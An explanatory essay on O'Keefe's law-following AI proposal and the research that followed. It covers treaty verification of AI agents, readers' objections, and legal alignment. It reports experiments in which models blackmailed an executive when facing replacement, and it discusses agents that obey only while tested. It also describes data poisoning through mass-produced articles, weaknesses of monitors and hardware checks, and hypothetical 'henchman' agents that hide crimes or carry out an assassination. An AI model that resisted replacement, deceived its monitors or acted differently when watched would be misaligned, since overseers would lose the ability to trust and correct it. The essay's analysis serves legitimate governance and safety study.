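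Several of Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposals resemble O'Keefe's terms. They would have the treaty name the AI agents it covers, because an agent might otherwise argue that treaties bind only states. A treaty could also make up for the lack of a court by creating its own tribunal, as the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea did. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, giving agents precedents to follow. But states can turn against a tribunal, and Maas and Olasunkanmi cite the disputes over the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body.

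They are less strict than O'Keefe about ambiguity. They think governments are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore national interests when several readings are defensible, so each side's agents might favor readings that suit that side. They think the parties may have to accept small differences to reach agreement. That may be realistic for many treaties, but in a deal like X and Y's, a small difference in how to calculate profits could be worth billions.

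X's fear of a corrupted legal process also takes a new form here, because the agent now does much of the interpreting. A state could publish masses of false evidence about how governments apply the treaty, hoping that agents will learn from it. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that a pro-Russian network has produced up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. They propose letting agents rely only on authenticated records.

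States could also require private developers to deploy only agents that follow the treaty. Even without such a requirement, companies could agree to bind their agents to common rules, such as bans on corporate espionage or sabotage. These rules would not be law, but the technical arrangement could be much the same.

### Checking the other side's agents

None of these commitments will reassure X unless someone can check Y's agents. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking of rules on large-scale AI into four tasks. For X and Y, an inspector would have to establish that:

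- the agent Y has declared is the one it actually runs;
- that agent has the required property, which here means that it follows the law;
- Y's known data centres are not running anything undeclared;
- Y has no hidden data centres.

A firm that wants to cheat will generally do it where the inspector is least likely to notice, so the arrangement is about as reliable as its weakest check.

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident of catching violations, but that violators could probably get around the technical methods until research improves them. *Hardware-Level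 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that most of the hardware methods best suited to treaties need more research or remain speculative. A newer proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would give inspectors raw evidence of how a firm uses its computing clusters.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for missing technology. But inspections can expose secrets, which is why O'Keefe wanted a confidential inspector. A chip feature called Confidential Computing might let an inspector test Y's model without being able to copy it and without Y seeing the questions. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic, though Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat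 current versions of Confidential Computing.

Small violations are harder to catch. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and the agent posting Y's cheques might need far fewer. They say their methods do not necessarily cover small deployments of powerful models, although the chip features and intercepting devices might. The promise not to race has the same weakness. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known language models required the computing power of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. A firm could therefore continue much forbidden research on equipment that inspectors are unlikely to find, though it would need more computing power to test many of the results at scale.

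The hardest task is establishing that an agent follows the law at all. Baker and colleagues explain how to run a test securely once a good one exists, and they acknowledge that existing tests are limited. An agent may also behave well only because it recognizes a test. Arms inspectors had an easier job. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a treaty that banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Nobody has a comparable way to tell a law-following agent from one that obeys only while watched.

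Inspectors must also allow for a firm that is trying to deceive them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which O'Keefe co-wrote, defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Because X fears deception, the inspection O'Keefe proposed in 2022 would need an audit at the highest level, which nobody can yet perform. Brundage and colleagues add that changes to a system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. X would therefore need continuous access, and some assurance that Y's later agents will be law-following too.

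Methods that rely on people are closer to ready. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Another suggestion is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. Rewards for whistleblowers could also help. But if Y's AI agents do most of the work, fewer employees will know about a diversion, and Maas and Olasunkanmi expect loyal AI agents to be less likely than people to expose one.

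X could ask for a promise that is easier to check. It might do better with fixed payments on fixed dates than with a share of profits that Y's agents help to calculate. Maas and Olasunkanmi observe that a state owed regular transfers will soon notice if they stop, whereas violations inside another state's own networks may take much longer to detect. With fixed payments, X would know that Y had broken the deal without having to find hidden money. But X would give up some of the gain if AGI proved more valuable than expected, and it would still need a court that Y's agents could not corrupt.

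## How readers answered, and what became of the idea

The posts attracted little attention when they came out. *Law-Following AI 1* received 18 points from reader votes on LessWrong and 35 on the Effective Altruism Forum. The second post, published the same day, received 5 and 19.

One reader, Aidan, called the sequence fantastic but had only just found it. Aidan had recently written a summary of research on AI and law, and had concluded that nobody had produced a thorough overview from a long-term perspective. None of the papers Aidan read for the summary cited O'Keefe. Aidan suggested turning the posts into a paper that others could cite. O'Keefe regretted that the posts were hard to find and said he might write one.

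### Which laws, and whose

The longest argument under the first post began with a commenter who thought that today's laws would give absurd results when applied to future technology. An advanced AI might follow fire regulations for buildings while constructing something in space, where there is no oxygen. The commenter's main example was mind uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer. The AI might classify uploading as murder and refuse to do it, or classify it as a medical procedure, work out the technique in five minutes and then spend years at medical school. If it found no relevant law, it might upload anyone it liked. It might also decide that it was only a piece of equipment and look for a doctor to press the start button. The commenter wanted people to consider the question seriously rather than let the wording of an old statute settle it.

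O'Keefe replied that he had meant a defined set of laws, not all of them, and had accidentally cut a passage saying so from an earlier draft. A critic would therefore have to show that the laws worth obeying are too few or too unimportant to bother with. He also thought his decision procedure would handle uploading sensibly. If lawmakers have never considered anything like it, its legality is uncertain, which counts against going ahead. The agent would explain why it had stopped, and its user could ask a court to declare the act lawful or try to get the law changed.

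This works for an act that might be murder, but less well for an act that no law addresses. People are usually allowed to do anything the law doesn't forbid, so an agent that reasons like a lawyer could conclude that there is no doubt to resolve.

The commenter then imagined a patient who asks the AI to cure their cancer. The AI knows of a drug but judges uploading to be better, so it mentions only uploading and lets the patient press for a change in the law. A human doctor who kept quiet about the drug would probably be breaking the law, so the AI's conduct fails O'Keefe's test of what a human could lawfully do. An AI that told the patient everything and then campaigned lawfully and very persuasively for the change would pass the test.

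Some laws remain on the books only because nobody enforces them as written. The commenter mentioned a ban on psychoactive substances that, read literally, covers almost every chemical, and loitering laws that police use only against homeless people. Such laws are awkward for LFAI because idealized legality ignores the chance of getting caught, so the agent would have to fully obey a rule that everyone else disregards. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, suggests that AI could concentrate on laws "that carry meaningful sanctions and are regularly enforced". That is sensible, but it would make idealized legality depend on police practice, which O'Keefe designed the test to exclude.

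In a comment on *Law-Following AI 3*, a reader whom O'Keefe addresses as Luke raised the more serious problem that a law-following agent would have handed Jews over to the Nazis in the 1940s and, earlier, turned in escaped slaves. O'Keefe agreed that this was tricky and said he had not had time to work through the existing literature on when breaking the law is morally permissible.

Boeglin argues that people should reform flawed laws for everyone rather than hold AI to different rules. But people living under a dictatorship usually can't reform the law, and those who hid refugees from the Nazis had to break it. Exempting the agent from unjust laws doesn't help much either. The regime would hardly agree to it, and a developer who did it alone would be relying on its own values, which law was supposed to replace. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept in *Law-Following AI* that such agents could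 become a tool of repression in an autocracy, and leave the problem open. This objection is the strongest any reader made, and it limits the proposal to places where the law deserves obedience.

Luke also asked whose law an agent should follow, since American privacy rules would take away rights Europeans now have. Luke thought one possibility was an international agreement built on documents like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. O'Keefe said that nobody was close to settling which legal system AI should follow, and that a practical first step would be AI that can apply whichever one it is given.

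Four years later, the question of which jurisdiction's law an AI system should follow is still open. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list the candidates: the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where the people it affects live. They suggest starting from the rules courts already use when legal systems conflict. They also ask who should choose, which matters because a developer free to choose would have reason to pick the most convenient country.

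Luke's last worry was that judges' decisions keep changing the law in countries such as Britain. O'Keefe replied that LFAI would force people to decide how to treat foreseeable changes. Some American judges regard a higher court's precedent as bad law even though that court has not overruled it, and an agent would need to know whether to follow the precedent or its likely replacement. By 2025 he and his co-authors had also noticed the danger that, if every agent adopts each new ruling immediately, a single district judge could change the behaviour of all of them, even by mistake. They suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

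### Law, wishes and values

The sequence reminded two commenters of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the short list of rules that govern robots in his fiction. O'Keefe, who admitted he had not read all of Asimov, replied that real law has a much richer record of interpretation, as well as outside bodies with the authority to settle disputes.

Rohin Shah had pressed O'Keefe harder in 2020. He doubted that training an AI to recognize illegal acts would be any easier than training it to recognize what its user wants, and thought the second kind of AI would be much more useful. O'Keefe expected AI to master formal material like statutes first. Shah replied that an AI has to understand language before it can understand law, and that by then it can also understand ordinary requests, since it has far more everyday text to learn from. O'Keefe agreed that this seemed true.

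Shah also imagined a legal code with a single law that required AI systems not to deceive their users and to do what they believe their users want. An AI that obeyed this law would already be aligned in Shah's sense, so obeying all the other laws as well must be harder. O'Keefe thought the extra difficulty would be modest, because the skills needed to interpret one law carry over to others.

Shah and O'Keefe were closer than this suggests. Shah said he would rather an AI learned the law than learned one true set of human values to pursue forever. O'Keefe likewise claimed in 2022 that law is an easier target than moral truth, and his argument never required it to be easier than following a user's wishes. Their remaining disagreement was mainly about enforcement.

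### The article that replaced the missing posts

O'Keefe told one commenter that he would defend law over values more fully in a later post, and he had planned to end the sequence with policy and technical proposals, but he stopped after four posts. Much of the missing material appeared three years later in *Law-Following AI*, a *Fordham Law Review* article he wrote with Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter. According to a footnote, the article partly "develops and modifies" the posts.

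They call the alternative to an LFAI an AI henchman, a loyal agent that obeys the law only when doing so serves its principal. A good henchman is often law-abiding, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. But it has no reason to betray its principal for a lighter sentence, its memory may be erasable, and it could hide its crimes even from the principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. They expect healthy demand for henchmen because every legal constraint on an agent disadvantages its principal in some way. Shah made the same point about the chauffeur who won't speed.

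In one of their invented cases, a president facing a difficult election in 2032 secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the opposing candidate. The agents take control of the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, killing everyone on board.

A president who gave this order to people would have to worry that some would refuse. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, and civil servants have a less clearly defined right to refuse. Anyone trying to seize power needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, so the chance that they will refuse protects everyone else. Replacing them with AI henchmen would weaken that protection, which is one reason *Law-Following AI* gives priority to agents in government.

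The soldier comparison is persuasive for an assassination order, which is clearly unlawful, but less helpful when the government's own lawyers have approved the order. The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open whether Congress could require agents to reject them. Agents that had to accept them would stop a rogue official but might not stop a president whose lawyers were willing to approve unlawful orders.

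The authors also want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights. The law already separates the two for young children, who have rights but few duties. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, they write, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. An agent's developer or user would still have to make sure that it follows the law.

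For sensitive government work, an agent would have to reach a minimum score on a law-following test before anyone could deploy it. The authors are less sure about requiring approval for private companies' agents, because it could hold back innovation and restrict personal freedom. There, the state might only require developers to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. Government agents could also refuse to deal with any agent that lacks proof of being law-following, which would give companies a commercial reason to build LFAIs even if henchmen remained legal.

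The promised defence of law over values begins with Google's Gemini image generator. Google had tried to make the generator's images more diverse, and in early 2024 it portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Many people concluded that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. The authors think law is a more legitimate constraint because elected representatives write much of it. They don't claim that law is always enough, or that AI agents should never reason about morality.

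The proposal had changed a good deal since 2022:

| | The 2022 posts | *Law-Following AI* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | The long-term future of AI | Life, liberty and the rule of law |
| Where it applies | AI agents generally | High-stakes work, above all government; unsure elsewhere |
| Which laws | A defined set, left open | Core constitutional, criminal and injury law first; the rest open |
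| Source of the duty | The agent acts as if human law applied to it | The law binds the agent itself |
| How to bring it about | Left for later posts | Tests before deployment, liability, cancelling unlawful official acts |

O'Keefe's view of LFAI's importance also changed. In 2022 he offered to help people find grants to work on it, provided it did not distract them from "more important alignment issues". In the 2025 article, he and his coauthors suggest that it may be among the most neglected and urgent topics in law. Most of the technical proposals he promised have still not appeared, and the coauthors acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make an advanced agent reliably obey any set of constraints.

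### Using law to teach

In October 2022, two months after O'Keefe's last post, John Nay proposed that AI should learn from law whether or not anyone enforces it. Statutes and court decisions record what a society values. Contract law shows how people deal with instructions that can't anticipate every situation. Nay wanted developers to turn this material into training data and have lawyers grade the AI's answers. An AI investment adviser, for example, could practise on cases about the duty to put a client's interests first. He wanted AI to absorb the spirit of the law, so Nay's AI would avoid breaking a neighbour's vase because it had learned that people value each other's property.

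Boeglin develops a similar idea, and compares law to a coach that AI can learn from as well as an umpire that calls fouls. Suppose you ask an assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, and the only good room costs $1,000 because the Indianapolis 500 is that day. The assistant would learn from the duties a human agent owes a principal that it should ignore a higher commission for its developer. It would use the rules for unclear instructions to help decide whether to check with you first. Criminal law would stop it from blackmailing the hotelier for a discount. O'Keefe's posts are mostly about conduct like the blackmail, though Boeglin also reprints O'Keefe's decision procedure as a way to handle legal doubt.

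Boeglin concedes that law gives less guidance on choosing between lawful options, and one suggestion is to leave those choices to the user. Some legal rules may also fit AI badly. For example, human agents must avoid conflicts of interest because people are tempted to put their own interests first, and an AI may not have that temptation. But its developer may, so Boeglin thinks the rule could still be useful.

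These approaches came together in January 2026 under the name "legal alignment". Kolt and colleagues, a group of seventeen that includes O'Keefe, Boeglin and Iason Gabriel, want AI to comply with legal rules, use legal methods of interpretation, and borrow legal structures such as the duty of loyalty. LFAI mainly covers compliance. Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a lower bound on good behaviour, to be combined with other methods. They also find support for O'Keefe's original test in a 2025 California statute on advanced AI, which refers to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

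### Instructions, tests and pretended obedience

AI companies already tell their models to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* quotes an early-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how the company's models should behave. That version prohibited the models from producing illegal content and from "directly taking illegal actions". Anthropic's original constitution for its Claude models, since replaced, called for the response least associated with illegal activity. O'Keefe and his co-authors take this as a sign that the industry considers LFAI feasible, though they say it is unclear how well the models comply. Such a general instruction also does not settle most of the readers' questions, including which country's law applies.

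There is some evidence that models recognize blatant illegality. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) reports an experiment by Mavi and colleagues, who gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help violating the laws of war, for example by targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the time, and the best refused more than 98 percent. But refusing to give advice is easier than staying within the law during a long task, when the illegal step may be a small part of the job and nobody has pointed it out. The Claude Mythos 5 incident also showed that what a model does can differ from its judgement of the act.

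Kolt and colleagues found that most evaluations measure how well AI performs legal work, such as interpreting contracts, rather than whether an agent obeys the law while doing other tasks. Researchers could test obedience by asking an agent to write an advertisement and checking whether the advertisement misleads customers.

Hernandez Delgado has few doubts about the legal half of the 2025 article. Spanish investment funds and British unit trusts are not legal persons, yet they hold their own assets, face legal claims and need a regulator's approval before they operate. An AI agent could have a similar status, with a reserved pool of money or computing power to pay its fines.

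Hernandez Delgado finds the technical half less convincing, objecting that O'Keefe and his co-authors show why law is more legitimate than a developer's values but not why it would be easier to instil. An agent might learn to obey only while someone is testing it, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". The supporting evidence includes Anthropic's experiments with 16 leading models in simulated companies. All of them did something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive, in at least some cases when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals, and explicit instructions not to do so only partly helped. The experiments show that a clear rule may fail to control a model, whatever the rule's source, but not that law is a worse target than values.

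Hernandez Delgado also argues that an agent trained on the letter of the law will look for loopholes, while one trained on its spirit has to make moral judgements, which brings back the disagreement over values. The danger of loopholes is real, and the 2025 article lists it as an open problem. The objection about moral judgements seems overstated. Judges who consider a statute's purpose make them too, but the text and earlier decisions limit those judgements, and O'Keefe's definition would have agents use the same methods.

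Hernandez Delgado's remedy is a standard test of whether an agent keeps refusing unlawful requests under pressure, explains its refusals correctly and still accepts lawful requests. Regulators would repeat the test after every major update. They should still expect some agents to break the law, just as they expect some people to, and keep the means to monitor agents and shut them down. That would restore much of the enforcement Shah argued for in 2020, while keeping the law-following design that he doubted anyone could guarantee.
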